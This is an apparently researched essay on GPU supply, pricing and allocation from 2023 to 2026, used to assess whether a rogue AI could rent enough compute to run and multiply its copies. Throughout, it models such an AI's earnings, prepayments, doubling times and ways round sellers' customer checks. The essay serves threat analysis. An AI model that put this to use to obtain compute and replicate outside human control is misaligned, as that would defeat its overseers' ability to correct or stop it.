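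A large model is expensive to start running but cheap per instance. At $2.35 per GPU-hour, 20 servers cost $376 an hour, or about $274,000 a month, and a typical three-month prepayment would come to more than $820,000. The AI would need that money before it had earned anything from the servers, and it would need a seller with 20 free servers in one place. The servers could produce 15,000 tokens a second. If each instance of the AI needed 50, they could run 300 instances at once for about $1.25 an hour each, though the real cost would be higher because agents constantly reread long documents.

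Small models, by contrast, can run on the kind of machine that is easiest to find, paid for or not, but they are less able to avoid mistakes or stay ahead of defenders who have the best models.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement depends on how sellers behave when GPUs are scarce. If they sell to the highest bidder, Segerie is right that earnings are what matters, but if they choose among customers, money helps the AI little. The 2024 exchange hardly touched on this. Ngo was thinking of governments and the police when he wrote that buying compute would be easy to stop, and Wijk imagined a market where anyone who looked could find machines.

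The participants also had different amounts of compute in mind. Wijk was asking whether rogue AIs could survive, which might take a few servers in enough places. Ngo was asking whether they could keep up with the leading laboratories, which would take tens of thousands of GPUs in one cluster. Wijk agreed with Ngo that they could not keep up unless development slowed down.

Who the buyer appears to be matters as much. A seller dealing with a rogue AI sees an account with a name, a payment method and perhaps a credit history. If the account appears to belong to an ordinary startup, the AI will get the usual terms, including the queue and the prepayment. If it appears to belong to a suspected criminal or a sanctioned customer, the seller has a reason to refuse at any price. Supporters of the money view tend to picture an anonymous customer whose payment is enough, while Ngo pictured one that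 investigators were already looking for. Market evidence can show how sellers treat an unknown startup, but the nearest evidence on customers they have to refuse comes from export controls.

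## Whether sellers ration by price or by customer: the shortage of 2023–2024

In 2023 AI companies wanted far more H100s than Nvidia could deliver. Sellers responded partly by raising prices and partly by choosing which customers to supply. Nvidia, which sells the chips, behaved differently from the cloud companies that rent them out.

The fullest account from the time is Clay Pascal's survey *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (August 2023). Pascal talked to cloud executives, founders and engineers, most of them anonymous, and labelled some of what he wrote as speculation. Company filings confirm parts of the survey.

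### Why there were too few H100s

TSMC could make enough silicon for Nvidia but could not package it fast enough. Packaging joins a GPU to its memory, and the H100 needs a complicated method called CoWoS. AIwire (2023) reported that TSMC could barely meet demand. The memory was also scarce, because it is hard to make and Pascal thought nearly all of it came from SK Hynix. He estimated that an H100 took about six months from the start of production to sale, so Nvidia could do little that summer for buyers who wanted more GPUs.

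ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and both OpenAI and the companies trying to match it needed GPUs. Pascal guessed that buyers wanted about 432,000 H100s, worth some $15 billion, when Nvidia's data-centre revenue had been $4.28 billion in the latest reported quarter. This rough total assumes that Meta wanted 100,000 H100s, as someone had told him. With his lower figure for Meta, 25,000, the total is 357,000. Both totals count some GPUs twice, once for the cloud company and once for its customer.

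The shortage also fed itself. Companies that feared missing out later reserved GPUs before they needed them, which left fewer for everyone else.

*GPU Shortage Intensifies*, a 2023 news summary, reports that cloud providers ran short first and AI companies of all sizes followed. Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2023 mentions GPUs in three passages and lists them among the things the company's data centres depend on, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Emphasizes Importance of GPU Supply for AI* (2023). The previous year's report did not mention them. One of Pascal's anonymous sources said Microsoft was making its own employees queue for GPUs.

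The question is how the sellers divided the chips that were available. Microsoft's ability to pay for more doesn't settle it, because no amount of money could buy chips that TSMC had not yet packaged. If Nvidia had auctioned its output, Microsoft would have got more and somebody else less.

### Prices, waits and minimum contracts

GPUs were expensive both to rent and to buy. SemiAnalysis' composite rental price was $6.62 per GPU-hour, more than twice its level in early 2026. AIwire put the retail price of an H100 card at around $30,000, about nine times what a Barron's writer estimated it cost Nvidia to make.

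Even so, the hardware was probably cheaper than it would have been in an auction. Pascal put the price of an eight-GPU server at $360,000–380,000, including support. Ignoring power, networking and idle hours, eight GPUs rented at $6.62 per GPU-hour bring in about $53 an hour, which would repay $370,000 in about 290 days. Long contracts paid less, and CoreWeave's *Prospectus*, published in March 2025 for its first public share sale, gives an expected payback of about two and a half years on the contracts it had at the end of 2024. But a company that could rent out its servers at close to the composite price had good reason to join the queue for Nvidia's chips.

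Pascal estimated that a start-up ordering 5,000 GPUs in August 2023 would have 2,000–4,000 of them running after four or five months and the rest by about six. T0@st gives a longer wait of 36 to 52 weeks for companies buying H100 servers (*NVIDIA AI GPU Customers Reportedly Selling Off Excess Hardware*). The start-up's wait was probably shorter because its cloud provider had already placed orders.

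Microsoft and Google had effectively run out of H100s for customers who wanted hundreds or thousands of them, and Amazon nearly had. Large companies that would normally have stayed with these providers were turning to neoclouds. Some neocloud customers still rented a handful of H100s on demand. Larger customers signed three-year contracts worth $10–50 million for what Pascal described as a few hundred to a few thousand GPUs.

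The upper ends of those two ranges are inconsistent. Over three years, $50 million would pay for 2,000 GPUs only at 95 cents per GPU-hour, but Google was quoting a little over $2 for the older A100. At $2, the $50 million would have paid for about 950 GPUs.

### How Nvidia divided its chips

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told analysts in February 2024 that the company tried to allocate its chips fairly and to avoid sending them to customers whose data centres were not ready. Pascal's sources described a more selective process, in which Nvidia gave each cloud company an allocation but also wanted to know who the final user would be, and preferred well-known companies and start-ups with impressive backgrounds. If a cloud company asked for 10,000 H100s for a customer Nvidia was excited about, Nvidia would generally supply them on top of the usual allocation.

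Pascal's example was Inflection, a young AI company in which Nvidia had invested. With that backing, being new did not keep it from getting chips. Inflection had more than 3,500 H100s running by August 2023, and its chief executive expected to have 22,000 by December. It was testing a large cluster at CoreWeave, another company Nvidia had invested in.

Nvidia's critics suspected it of selling fewer GPUs to companies developing rival chips, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Pascal repeated this but labelled it speculation. He also wrote that CoreWeave had more H100s than Google, but he was comparing the 35,000–40,000 that CoreWeave had booked with the roughly 25,000 that Google already had.

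The tie between Nvidia and CoreWeave is better documented. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) describes a regulatory filing under which Nvidia, a CoreWeave shareholder, must buy any capacity that CoreWeave's customers don't use, through 2032. Bloomberg traces the deal to April 2023. The filing shows that Nvidia was willing to carry some of CoreWeave's risk. Moving CoreWeave up the queue for H100s would also have made sense for a shareholder, but the filing isn't evidence that Nvidia did so.

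Personal appeals are harder to assess. Larry Ellison, co-founder of the cloud and software company Oracle, told analysts in September 2024 that he and Elon Musk had taken Huang to dinner and "begged" for more GPUs (Gerut, 2024, *Larry Ellison and Elon Musk ‘begged’ Nvidia’s Jensen Huang for more GPUs*). Ellison recalled saying, "Please take our money," and said that it worked. Nvidia declined to comment. Gerut does not report how many GPUs resulted from the dinner, or whether Oracle would have got them anyway.

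Oracle's position in AI computing had other causes besides Ellison's courting of Huang, which Fortune (2025) later called the only reason. According to Pascal, Oracle had been the first cloud company to offer A100s and had worked with Nvidia to host a cluster. His sources also thought Nvidia liked Oracle because it wasn't building competing chips.

Another of Ellison's remarks is more useful because he made it as a seller. In December 2023 he said that Oracle had supplied the GPUs for the first version of Grok, and that Musk's company xAI had wanted "a lot more GPUs than we gave them", according to The Stack's *Larry Ellison*. Ellison had an interest in making demand sound strong. Still, if Musk, one of the world's richest men, could not rent as many GPUs as he wanted, money alone was not enough at that scale.

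The venture capital firms that rented GPUs at low rates to their own portfolio companies in effect received equity in return, which a buyer with only cash could not offer.

All these cases involve buyers of hundreds or thousands of GPUs, and most concern Nvidia's own choices. An AI looking for 8 or 64 would have dealt with a cloud company, not Nvidia, so how those companies treated ordinary renters matters more.

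### Who rented from CoreWeave

CoreWeave's *Prospectus* is the best evidence on this, because investors can sue over false statements in it. Long-term contracts brought in 20% of the company's revenue in 2022, 88% in 2023 and 96% in 2024. Total revenue grew from $16 million in 2022 to $1.9 billion in 2024, while on-demand revenue grew far more slowly, from about $13 million to about $76 million.

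Most of CoreWeave's on-demand revenue came from customers who already had contracts and temporarily needed extra GPUs. If that held in 2024, everyone else spent less than $38 million on on-demand GPUs. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that would rent about 1,450 GPUs for the year. CoreWeave had 53,000 GPUs at the start of the year and more than 250,000 at the end.

These figures cover what CoreWeave sold, so they don't show whom it refused. Small customers may have gone elsewhere. But CoreWeave had little for them to rent, because it generally ordered servers only after a customer had signed a contract for them, and then needed about three months to install them. Contracts typically ran for two to five years. Customers paid for the GPUs whether or not they used them, with 15–25% of the total contract value due in advance.

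Microsoft was CoreWeave's biggest customer, providing 35% of its revenue in 2023 and 62% in 2024. Although Microsoft is a hyperscaler with its own allocation from Nvidia, it paid about $1.2 billion in 2024 to rent from this neocloud.

### Why a seller might turn down more money

Economists have studied several reasons why a seller might prefer a queue to a higher price, and these reasons lead to different predictions about how the seller would treat a stranger with plenty of cash.

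One reason for sellers not to raise prices in a shortage is that customers resent it. In telephone surveys, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986, *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*) found that people accepted price rises that protected a firm's profits but thought it unfair to raise prices just because demand had gone up. In figures reproduced in McGraw Hill's *Ethical dilemmas*, 82% called it unfair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm, and 74% called it unfair to auction a scarce doll to the highest bidder.

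Nvidia had reason to worry about resentment, because its biggest customers bought from it repeatedly and several were developing their own chips. Its wide margins are consistent with that worry, since survey respondents objected to raising prices during a shortage. But the respondents were members of the public, and companies that negotiate large contracts may think differently. Pascal also reported that Nvidia raised prices "to some extent". Where the fairness explanation applies, neither new nor existing buyers can move up the queue by offering more money.

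Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss explained in 1981 why banks refuse some borrowers instead of charging them more. Higher interest rates drive away safe borrowers and attract risky ones, so above a certain rate the bank earns less. A cloud company offering a three-year contract faces a similar problem, because the customer may go bankrupt before it ends.

Suppose half the applicants are safe and will pay up to $2.50 per GPU-hour. The other half are risky and will pay up to $3.50, but on average go bankrupt halfway through the contract. The seller can't tell them apart. At $2.50 everyone applies, and the seller collects an average of $1.88 per contracted GPU-hour. At $3.50 only the risky ones apply, and it collects $1.75. The seller earns more at $2.50, even if it has to turn applicants away.

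The comparison with banks is imperfect because a cloud company keeps its GPUs when a customer goes bankrupt, and in a shortage it can quickly rent them to someone else. Credit risk therefore explains large prepayments better than it explains refusals. A customer who paid for all three years in advance would carry no credit risk.

Lenders also look at who the customer is, and CoreWeave paid for servers by borrowing against contracts that were generally with investment-grade customers. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, a three-year contract for eight GPUs is worth about $526,000. A customer who prepays 15–25% contributes $79,000–131,000 towards a $370,000 server, and lenders can supply the rest. If they won't lend against an unknown customer's contract, that customer has to prepay about 70% to cover the server. On this explanation, an unknown customer can still get compute but needs several times as much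 cash at the start.

Dennis Carlton's explanation is less favorable to a buyer the seller doesn't know. In *The Theory of Allocation and Its Implications for Marketing and Industrial Structure* (1991), he argued that using prices to allocate goods has its own costs. A seller who knows its customers can sometimes do better by choosing who gets what, and then a buyer's reputation matters as well as the price it offers.

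This fits Nvidia's interest in the final user. In a shortage, customers order more than they need, and a seller who knows them can guess which orders are inflated. But Nvidia does not seem to have guessed well. According to Tom's Hardware's *Buyers of Nvidia's highest-end H100 AI GPU are reportedly reselling them*, some companies were reselling H100s or cutting their orders in 2024 because the chips had become easier to get and unused ones were expensive to keep.

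Of two other theories, one roughly fits the cloud companies and the other fits Nvidia. Wilson (1989), in *Efficient and Competitive Rationing*, found that contracts giving each customer a priority rank can achieve most of the efficiency gains of constantly changing prices, and that they are common in capital-intensive industries whose output can't be stored. GPU time fits that description well, because an unused hour can't be sold later. At CoreWeave, customers with long contracts had guaranteed GPUs, and on-demand customers shared what was left. Anyone who can afford a long contract can buy priority, so this kind of rationing is compatible with the view that money is the binding constraint.

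Gilbert and Klemperer (1993) showed in *An Equilibrium Theory of Rationing* that a seller can profit from keeping its price low enough to cause rationing when customers must invest to use the product, because the low price compensates them for the investment. Nvidia's customers write their software for its programming system, CUDA, and moving to another company's chips takes time. This could explain why Nvidia did not charge as much as it could have, but not why it preferred some customers to others.

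None of these theories explains the whole shortage. The credit and priority theories fit the cloud companies best, and under both, a buyer who can pay enough up front can get GPUs. Carlton's theory fits Nvidia's selectivity better, and under it a buyer's reputation counts for more. Nvidia's choices would have affected an AI renting from a neocloud indirectly, through the number of GPUs the neocloud had.

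### What a newcomer with money could get

The table sets out the options in mid-2023 for a buyer with money but no history.

| Option | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A few H100s on demand | High hourly price, no commitment | None, if any were free |
| Hundreds from a hyperscaler | Little or nothing on offer | Unknown |
| A few hundred from a neocloud | About $10 million or more over three years, part in advance | Roughly four to six months |
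| Buying servers | $360,000–380,000 for eight GPUs, plus space in a data centre | 36–52 weeks |

The buyer from the first section has $1 million a month and no savings. A three-year contract that took its whole income would be worth $36 million and require a prepayment of $5.4–9 million. The buyer would save for five to nine months, then wait four to six more for the GPUs, so the first would arrive nine to 15 months after it started saving. A $10 million contract would need a prepayment of $1.5–2.5 million, and the buyer could have GPUs after about six to nine months.

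There is little evidence on what premium a newcomer paid. Oracle quoted one of Pascal's sources close to $4 an hour for an A100, nearly twice Google's quote for the same hardware and commitment. Oracle was telling customers that it had tens of thousands of H100s on the way, while Google was struggling to get them, so Oracle may have been charging more for availability. The quote may also have been one salesperson's opening offer.

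Delay is a different kind of limit from the ones in the formula C = min(M/p, Q), because a buyer in a queue will eventually get its GPUs. It matters a lot for an AI that is trying to grow. The growth model in the section on money assumed that a copy could start as soon as the AI had paid for it. Suppose instead that the GPUs arrive L days after payment. If the population would grow at a rate a with immediate delivery, it now grows at a slower rate λ, where

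λ = a × e^(−λL)

The copies that start today are the ones the AI paid for L days ago, when fewer copies were earning money.

Extra income speeds up copying much less when there is a queue for GPUs. A copy that earns $100 an hour on eight GPUs, and pays one month's rent in advance at $6.62 per GPU-hour, would double every 24 days with immediate delivery and every 83 days with a 150-day wait. If it earned $200 an hour, the doubling time would fall to under eight days with immediate delivery, but only to 53 days with the wait.

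### How far this supports the access view

The evidence supports the access view for buyers who wanted thousands of GPUs, or a few hundred within weeks. The hyperscalers had almost none to offer, and even companies as rich as Microsoft and xAI could not get as many as they wanted. The shortage lasted longest for the biggest buyers. Waits became much shorter in 2024 and Amazon began letting customers schedule short H100 rentals, but companies training their own large models, such as OpenAI, still did not have enough GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware.

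That claim holds up less well for a patient buyer who wanted a few hundred GPUs. Pascal wrote that most of the neoclouds' larger customers were new start-ups his readers might not have heard of yet. These start-ups got contracts in the middle of the shortage, so sellers didn't reserve all their GPUs for well-known companies. However, the start-ups may have had investors who could vouch for them, which a rogue AI would not.

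The evidence is thinnest at the smallest scale. Some people were renting a handful of H100s on demand in 2023, but nobody seems to have recorded how many others tried and failed.

Records of refused offers would largely settle whether sellers rationed by price or by customer. A useful record would give the number of GPUs requested, the price and prepayment offered, the length of the contract, how long the customer had been in business, and the seller's answer. Researchers could then compare new and established customers who made the same offer. If new customers succeeded once they offered, say, 30% more, access was a soft limit and the premium for having no history was 30%. If they failed however much they offered, access was a hard limit.

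Brokers and neoclouds presumably have some of these records in their sales systems, and Nvidia must have records of its allocations. Even complete records would omit customers who never asked because they expected a refusal. Researchers could avoid that problem by sending cloud companies requests for GPUs that differ only in the price offered or the customer's history, much as economists have long studied hiring by sending employers job applications that are identical except for one detail. They would have to run the experiment during a shortage, when sellers have enough other buyers to turn some away.

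## Whether spare capacity leaves money as the only limit: the glut of late 2024 and 2025

Compute providers that had turned customers away in 2023 were competing for them a year later. By August 2024, a buyer could get a few days of H100 time at auction for $1–2 per GPU-hour. If money is ever the only limit on a rogue AI, it should have been the only limit between then and the end of 2025.

### How far prices fell

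*$2 H100s* (Cheah, 2024) traced the first part of the fall. Cheah had co-founded a company that runs AI models on rented GPUs, so he knew the market well and benefited from lower prices. *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025), a review of GPU sellers, covers March 2025. The low point comes from SemiAnalysis' index of one-year contracts.

| When | H100 price per GPU-hour | Kind of price | Source |
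|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4.70, rising to over $8 | Market rental rates | Cheah |
| 2023 | $4 or more | Three- to five-year contracts | Cheah |
| Early 2024 | About $2.85 | Usual rate at several providers | Cheah |
| August 2024 | $1–2 | Auctions of small slices, for days or weeks | Cheah |
| October 2024 | $2.85 or more | Long contracts on offer | Cheah |
| March 2025 | $2.99 | Posted on-demand rate | Patel and colleagues |
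| March 2025 | $1–2 | Lowest spot quotes | Patel and colleagues |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |

The drop from $8 to $1.70 is 79%, but $8 is what desperate start-ups paid in 2023, while $1.70 is the rate for a one-year commitment. SemiAnalysis' composite index fell by 58% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025. Rents in China fell by about the same proportion. According to TechSpot, the rent for an eight-GPU H100 server there fell from around 180,000 yuan a month to 75,000, or from about $4.30 per GPU-hour to $1.77.

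Posted on-demand rates fell less than spot and auction prices. Lambda sold so much on-demand time that other sellers usually followed when it changed its rate. Hyperscalers charged more to begin with and cut their prices later. In June 2025 Amazon reduced its on-demand price for H100s by 44% and for H200s by 25%, according to AWS's *Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances* (2025).

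### Why there were too many H100s

The glut arose partly because many of the H100s that companies ordered in 2023 arrived in 2024, when some buyers no longer needed them.

Many of those buyers had also signed multi-year contracts. Cheah describes providers in 2023 pushing for terms of three to five years, typically with 50–100% paid upfront, far more than the 15–25% that CoreWeave collected. Start-ups signed because it got them to the front of the queue. Once they had trained their models, they no longer needed the GPUs they had paid for.

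Reselling unused GPU time at a loss made sense. A start-up that has already paid $4 for a GPU-hour loses all $4 if the GPU sits idle, but only $2.50 if somebody rents it for $1.50. Most of these resellers had 8 to 64 nodes to spare, and they undercut the main providers to be sure of finding a customer. Cheah thought auctions and open listings pushed prices down the most.

New sellers also had reason to accept low prices. The investor David Cahn, whom Willison (2024) quoted that July, compared GPU clouds to airlines, which have high fixed costs and low running costs, so competition tends to push prices down to running costs. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for an H100 server costs about 13 cents per GPU-hour before cooling, so the owner of an idle server gains from almost any offer. Contract prices nevertheless stayed well above that level.

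Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for others to use, also reduced demand for training. Meta's Llama 3 and its rivals were good enough that many companies stopped training their own models and adapted a published one. Cheah estimated that adapting a model took four nodes or fewer, usually one, while training even a small model from scratch took at least 16. He also estimated that fewer than 50 teams in the world wanted 16 or more nodes of H100s, and that more than 50 clusters of that size existed. These are one person's rough estimates, and they don't show how many of the clusters were idle. Meanwhile, the biggest developers were moving from rented clusters to their own.

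The last cause was Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the B200 and the GB200. In March 2025 Jensen Huang joked that once Blackwell shipped in volume, "you couldn't even give Hoppers away", meaning the H100 and H200. Patel and colleagues calculated that an H100 would have to rent for $0.98 an hour to compete with a GB200 at $2.20. (That is 55% less, though their text gives 65%.)

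The price of an H100 never fell that far, partly because of open-weight models. They helped cause the glut by reducing demand for training, but they also helped end it by giving thousands of companies a reason to rent GPUs to run them. The release of DeepSeek's model briefly steadied H200 prices and even raised them in early 2025. Late that year, SemiAnalysis found demand for H100s holding firm or growing as companies adopted open-weight models.

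### What a small buyer could get

In mid-2023, a newcomer who wanted a few hundred GPUs had to sign a contract for about $10 million and wait four to six months. In March 2025, a newcomer could rent one eight-GPU server at the usual on-demand rate of $23.92 an hour, or $574 a day, and stop at any time. Most customers no longer signed contracts of one to three years. Nebius and Crusoe could often supply 128 GPUs within two days of a customer's first call.

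Some companies rented out whole clusters for short periods. Together AI and SFCompute resold spare capacity, and the research group Epoch AI described SFCompute as building a spot market for compute. Amazon let customers reserve 512 GPUs for up to two weeks and extend the reservation. Reservations like these gave outsiders something close to the short rentals that venture capital firms had kept for the companies they funded.

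The lowest prices came with conditions. Nebius charged about $1.50 an hour for on-demand H100s, half of Lambda's rate, but guaranteed that price only for the first thousand hours a month. If those were GPU-hours, an eight-GPU server would use them up in just over five days. Some neoclouds sold idle capacity at a discount but could take it back, typically with seven days' notice, if a better-paying customer appeared. Spot customers might get one minute's notice. Losing capacity so abruptly would ruin a training run, but an AI running many separate copies would lose only some of them.

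A buyer with a small model didn't need H100s. Nvidia's L40S had a third of the H100's performance at a fifth of the price, so each dollar bought about two-thirds more performance, although the chip was poor at training across several nodes. AMD and Intel sold alternatives that Cheah's company had tested, and cryptocurrency miners were offering their old GPUs for rent. Cheah thought these cards ran models of under 10 billion parameters decently and very cheaply.

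The number of sellers may have mattered as much as the prices. Suppose each seller would refuse an unknown customer nine times out of ten, and each decides independently (both assumptions are invented). If five sellers have GPUs free, the chance that all of them refuse is 59%. If 100 do, it falls to about one in 38,000, even though no seller has become less careful. The calculation fails if the sellers all apply the same rule, because a customer who fails one check would then fail them all.

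### The money view in its best year

The buyer with $1 million a month could have afforded 458 H100s at $2.99 an hour. Four sellers could have supplied that many within days by providing 128 each. Epoch AI thought cloud companies could generally provide hundreds or low thousands of GPUs for weeks or months almost immediately. For this buyer, Q was larger than M/p in the formula C = min(M/p, Q), so money was the binding constraint.

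The growth model leads to the same conclusion for a poor AI. Even in a buyers' market, a copy that earns $20 an hour on eight GPUs would have lost money at the standard on-demand rate of $23.92 an hour for all eight. It would have needed a cheaper contract, which required saving for a prepayment, or a spot machine, which it might lose.

At spot prices, the money limit almost disappears. At $1.50 per GPU-hour, the copy pays $12 an hour and keeps $8. If it can start a new copy with one day's rent, $288, the population doubles about once a day. One copy would become 256 in about nine days, and together they would fill 2,048 GPUs. This is unrealistic, because every copy would have to find $20 an hour of work immediately and avoid interruptions. But it shows that savings matter very little when GPUs are cheap and require no prepayment. The AI would soon run short of work or spare machines, and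 if it ran short of machines, access would be the limit again.

Nobody knows how many machines were spare, and reports of idle capacity are a poor guide. The largest numbers come from China, where local governments had backed thousands of data centres. According to TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers*, local sources thought up to 80% of new capacity was unused. Developing Telecoms, citing Reuters, put utilisation as low as 20–30% and counted more than 100 projects cancelled in 2024. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) gives a utilisation rate below 5% for privately held servers, but this figure is for ordinary processors, not GPUs.

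Much of this capacity was idle because it didn't suit customers. Some centres had the wrong mix of GPUs. Others were in remote areas with cheap power, where they could train models but were too far from users to run services that need immediate answers. Some operators left their machines off rather than rent them at a loss. A higher offer could have changed their minds, so money was still the limit for those machines.

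Buyers also had no easy way to find the surplus. In July 2025 China was planning a national, state-run cloud service to sell it, according to Malay Mail (2025). The government would have had less reason to plan the service if the data centres could easily have sold their spare computing time themselves.

### What money still could not buy quickly

Very large clusters stayed hard to rent throughout. Patel and colleagues knew of five companies that could reliably run clusters of 10,000 or more GPUs: Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. CoreWeave still rarely accepted short rentals.

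Reliability partly explains why there were so few. Patel and Nishball reported in 2024 that a top operator's cluster of 512 H100s typically had a failure every seven days. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 10,000 would have one about every nine hours, and most training jobs stop when a single server fails. The owner therefore needs spare machines and engineers who can find faults fast. Most of the 100 or so sellers had neither the GPUs nor the experience, so the glut did little to help anyone who wanted to train a very large model, and tens of thousands of GPUs still took about half a year to obtain.

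Prices followed a similar pattern. Small amounts of H100 time sold for $1–2, but Cheah expected big clusters to keep renting for $2.90 or more because the customers who needed them had no alternative. One seller, Voltage Park, charged more for H100s joined by InfiniBand, the fast network that training jobs use, than for those with an ordinary connection.

Newer chips went to favoured customers first. By October 2024 Nvidia had sold out of its Blackwell chips for the following year. CoreWeave received early shipments because of its close ties with Nvidia, and companies that install a new generation first can sign their preferred customers to long contracts before anyone else has stock. Amazon began selling access to B200 servers in May 2025, but only as reservations for fixed periods, and in June it added plans that require a commitment of one or three years.

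A rogue AI that could rent only H100s could still have run, but at a disadvantage. Patel and colleagues estimated that a GB200 system cut the cost of running a model by 75% and of training one by 56%, so an AI on H100s would have paid about four times as much per token as a laboratory on GB200s, and more than twice as much for the same training. This supports Richard Ngo's doubt that rogue AIs could keep up with the leading developers, even in a year when they could easily have found somewhere to run.

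Amazon called GPUs "a scarce resource" when it announced its price cuts, three months after Patel and colleagues had described a buyers' market. Amazon's phrase is marketing, but both descriptions can be right, because a customer who wanted eight H100s could choose from dozens of sellers, while one who wanted thousands of B200s could not.

### How long it lasted

The glut lasted 17 months, counting from the cheap auctions of August 2024 to the end of 2025. Renters took up most of the remaining spare capacity in January and February 2026. By this count, the glut covered a little over a third of the time between January 2023 and October 2026, or about half if it began when prices reached $2.85 in early 2024. Neither glut nor shortage has been the normal state of this market by either count.

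People in the market misjudged this at the time. Patel and colleagues expected H100 prices to keep falling in the medium to long term, and SemiAnalysis later recalled that most observers in the autumn of 2025 still took a steep decline for granted. The 2024 argument about rogue AIs, which held that GPUs were easy to find, may have a similar weakness. It was written in May of that year, when H100s already cost much less than in 2023 and waits were getting shorter.

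Low prices also discouraged new supply of the older chips. Cheah put the cost of installing and maintaining an H100 at $50,000 or more, before electricity. He calculated that a new one would earn less than the stock market if it rented for under $2.85 an hour, and would lose money below $1.65, even if customers rented it for every hour of its five-year life. He advised renting H100s instead of buying them. Companies continued to buy Blackwell chips, so the total supply of compute kept growing, but the stock of cheap older GPUs could not grow for long at those prices.

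For a rogue AI, though, the length of the glut might matter less than how much compute it could keep afterwards. An AI that started renting in 2025 could have kept its H100s into the shortage of 2026 by continuing to pay, as other customers did, but how long it could keep them would have depended on its rental terms. A copy earning $20 an hour that signed a one-year contract at $1.70 in October 2025 could have covered its rent until October 2026, when completed rentals averaged $2.74 and it could no longer afford to renew. A copy on a spot machine, or on a discounted one that the seller could reclaim in seven days, might have lost it as soon as somebody offered more.

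## What a new buyer could get in the shortage of 2026

In March 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that it had tried to find eight nodes of H100s or H200s, only 64 GPUs in total. Half the providers it asked had sold out completely, and most had none coming off contract. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online across the market before August or September. A year earlier, a newcomer could often get 128 GPUs from Nebius or Crusoe within two days.

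One-year H100 rental prices rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35. That rise alone would have cut what a buyer with $1 million a month could afford from about 806 GPUs to 583, and a buyer who found no seller would have got none. SemiAnalysis was a well-connected firm with laboratories to introduce, so a stranger would probably have done worse.

### Where the spare capacity went

Demand rose faster than almost anyone had expected. Companies were running AI agents such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for hours at a time, and Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in one quarter. Image and video generators and open-weight models also needed GPUs.

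A shortage of memory chips reduced supply. Contract prices for some types were heading towards four or five times their level a year earlier, and server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen. Some GPU companies then delayed or abandoned new clusters because they no longer expected to earn enough from them. The big laboratories also renewed leases on their old H100s and H200s, which kept those GPUs off the market. Some customers renewed H100 leases at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, and a few signed until 2028.

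SemiAnalysis thought that AI tools were worth perhaps five to ten times what users paid for them, so rents could rise a lot before customers cut back. If so, a rogue AI would have been bidding against companies that could afford much higher rents. The copy in the growth model, which earns $20 an hour on eight GPUs, could not have outbid them.

### Prices from spring to December

One-year H100 contracts cost between $2.10 and $2.70 in April, according to SemiAnalysis. The firm later put the rise over the past year at 60%, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026. A 60% rise from $1.70 gives about $2.72. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) lists the H100's "implied" rental price as $2.95 on 28 November but doesn't name the index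 behind the figure.

Rents rose much more for newer chips than for the H100. Asianet Newsable reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, using data from the broker Ornn, found that by late October rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. In EconoTimes' November figures, an H200 cost $6.88 an hour, a B200 $9.52 and a B300 $10.85. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory, yet it cost more than twice as much. An AI whose model ran well on H100s would have escaped most of the price rise.

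By then there were signs that the shortage was easing, though not for everyone. Contract prices for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November. According to Investing.com's *Musk*, a news summary in German, this was the first monthly fall for many contracts, and SemiAnalysis did not attribute it to weaker demand. SpaceX cut its rate for smaller Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to $10–12, according to Sen. It also offered some 50,000 H200s for early 2027 at around $5, when Ornn's transaction price was $6.53. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply" in recent weeks.

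Nvidia gave a different picture on its November earnings call. It said that its cloud customers' GPUs were fully in use and that some customers were renewing multi-year leases on H100-generation chips at up to twice the original rate, according to IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*, a Chinese news report. Nvidia has an interest in reporting strong demand, and its statement covers only GPUs already installed, so there could still be unsold servers.

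Elon Musk said that deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper while clusters joined by very fast networks were getting more expensive (EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026)). That could explain why some prices fell as others rose. SpaceX rents out both, so he isn't neutral, but its price cuts fit his claim about smaller deployments. If he is right, the shortage eased first for buyers who wanted to run copies of a model and last for those who wanted to train a large one.

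### Why the price measures disagree

The mid-October gap between $2.74 for completed rentals and $3.53 for advertised rates exists partly because the two figures are calculated differently. According to EconoTimes, the index of completed rentals gives more weight to larger rentals, while the advertised rate is the median of 36 listed prices from 34 providers, so a small seller counts as much as a large one.

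Suppose one company rents out 9,000 GPUs at $2.60, and three small ones rent out 100 each at $3.50, $3.60 and $4.00. The median listed price is $3.55, and the volume-weighted average is $2.64. A newcomer who can't get into the big company's queue will pay closer to $3.55.

The type of seller matters even more. CCIR's *Reference Rates for GPU Compute Markets* (2026) sorts providers into three tiers by the quality of their networks, servers and support. On 26 April, an H100 cost $6.52, $3.59 or $2.69 depending on the tier. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, a guide to the indices of the price-data firm Silicon Data, puts hyperscalers' prices at about $7.40 and neoclouds' at about $2.60, and notes that hyperscalers rarely change theirs.

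That probably explains why SemiAnalysis' composite index barely moved while contract prices jumped. The composite gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces, and it rejects any price that jumps implausibly far in one step. When a source stops reporting, the composite carries its last price forward for a limited time, so a seller that has run out of GPUs can still count toward the index at its old price.

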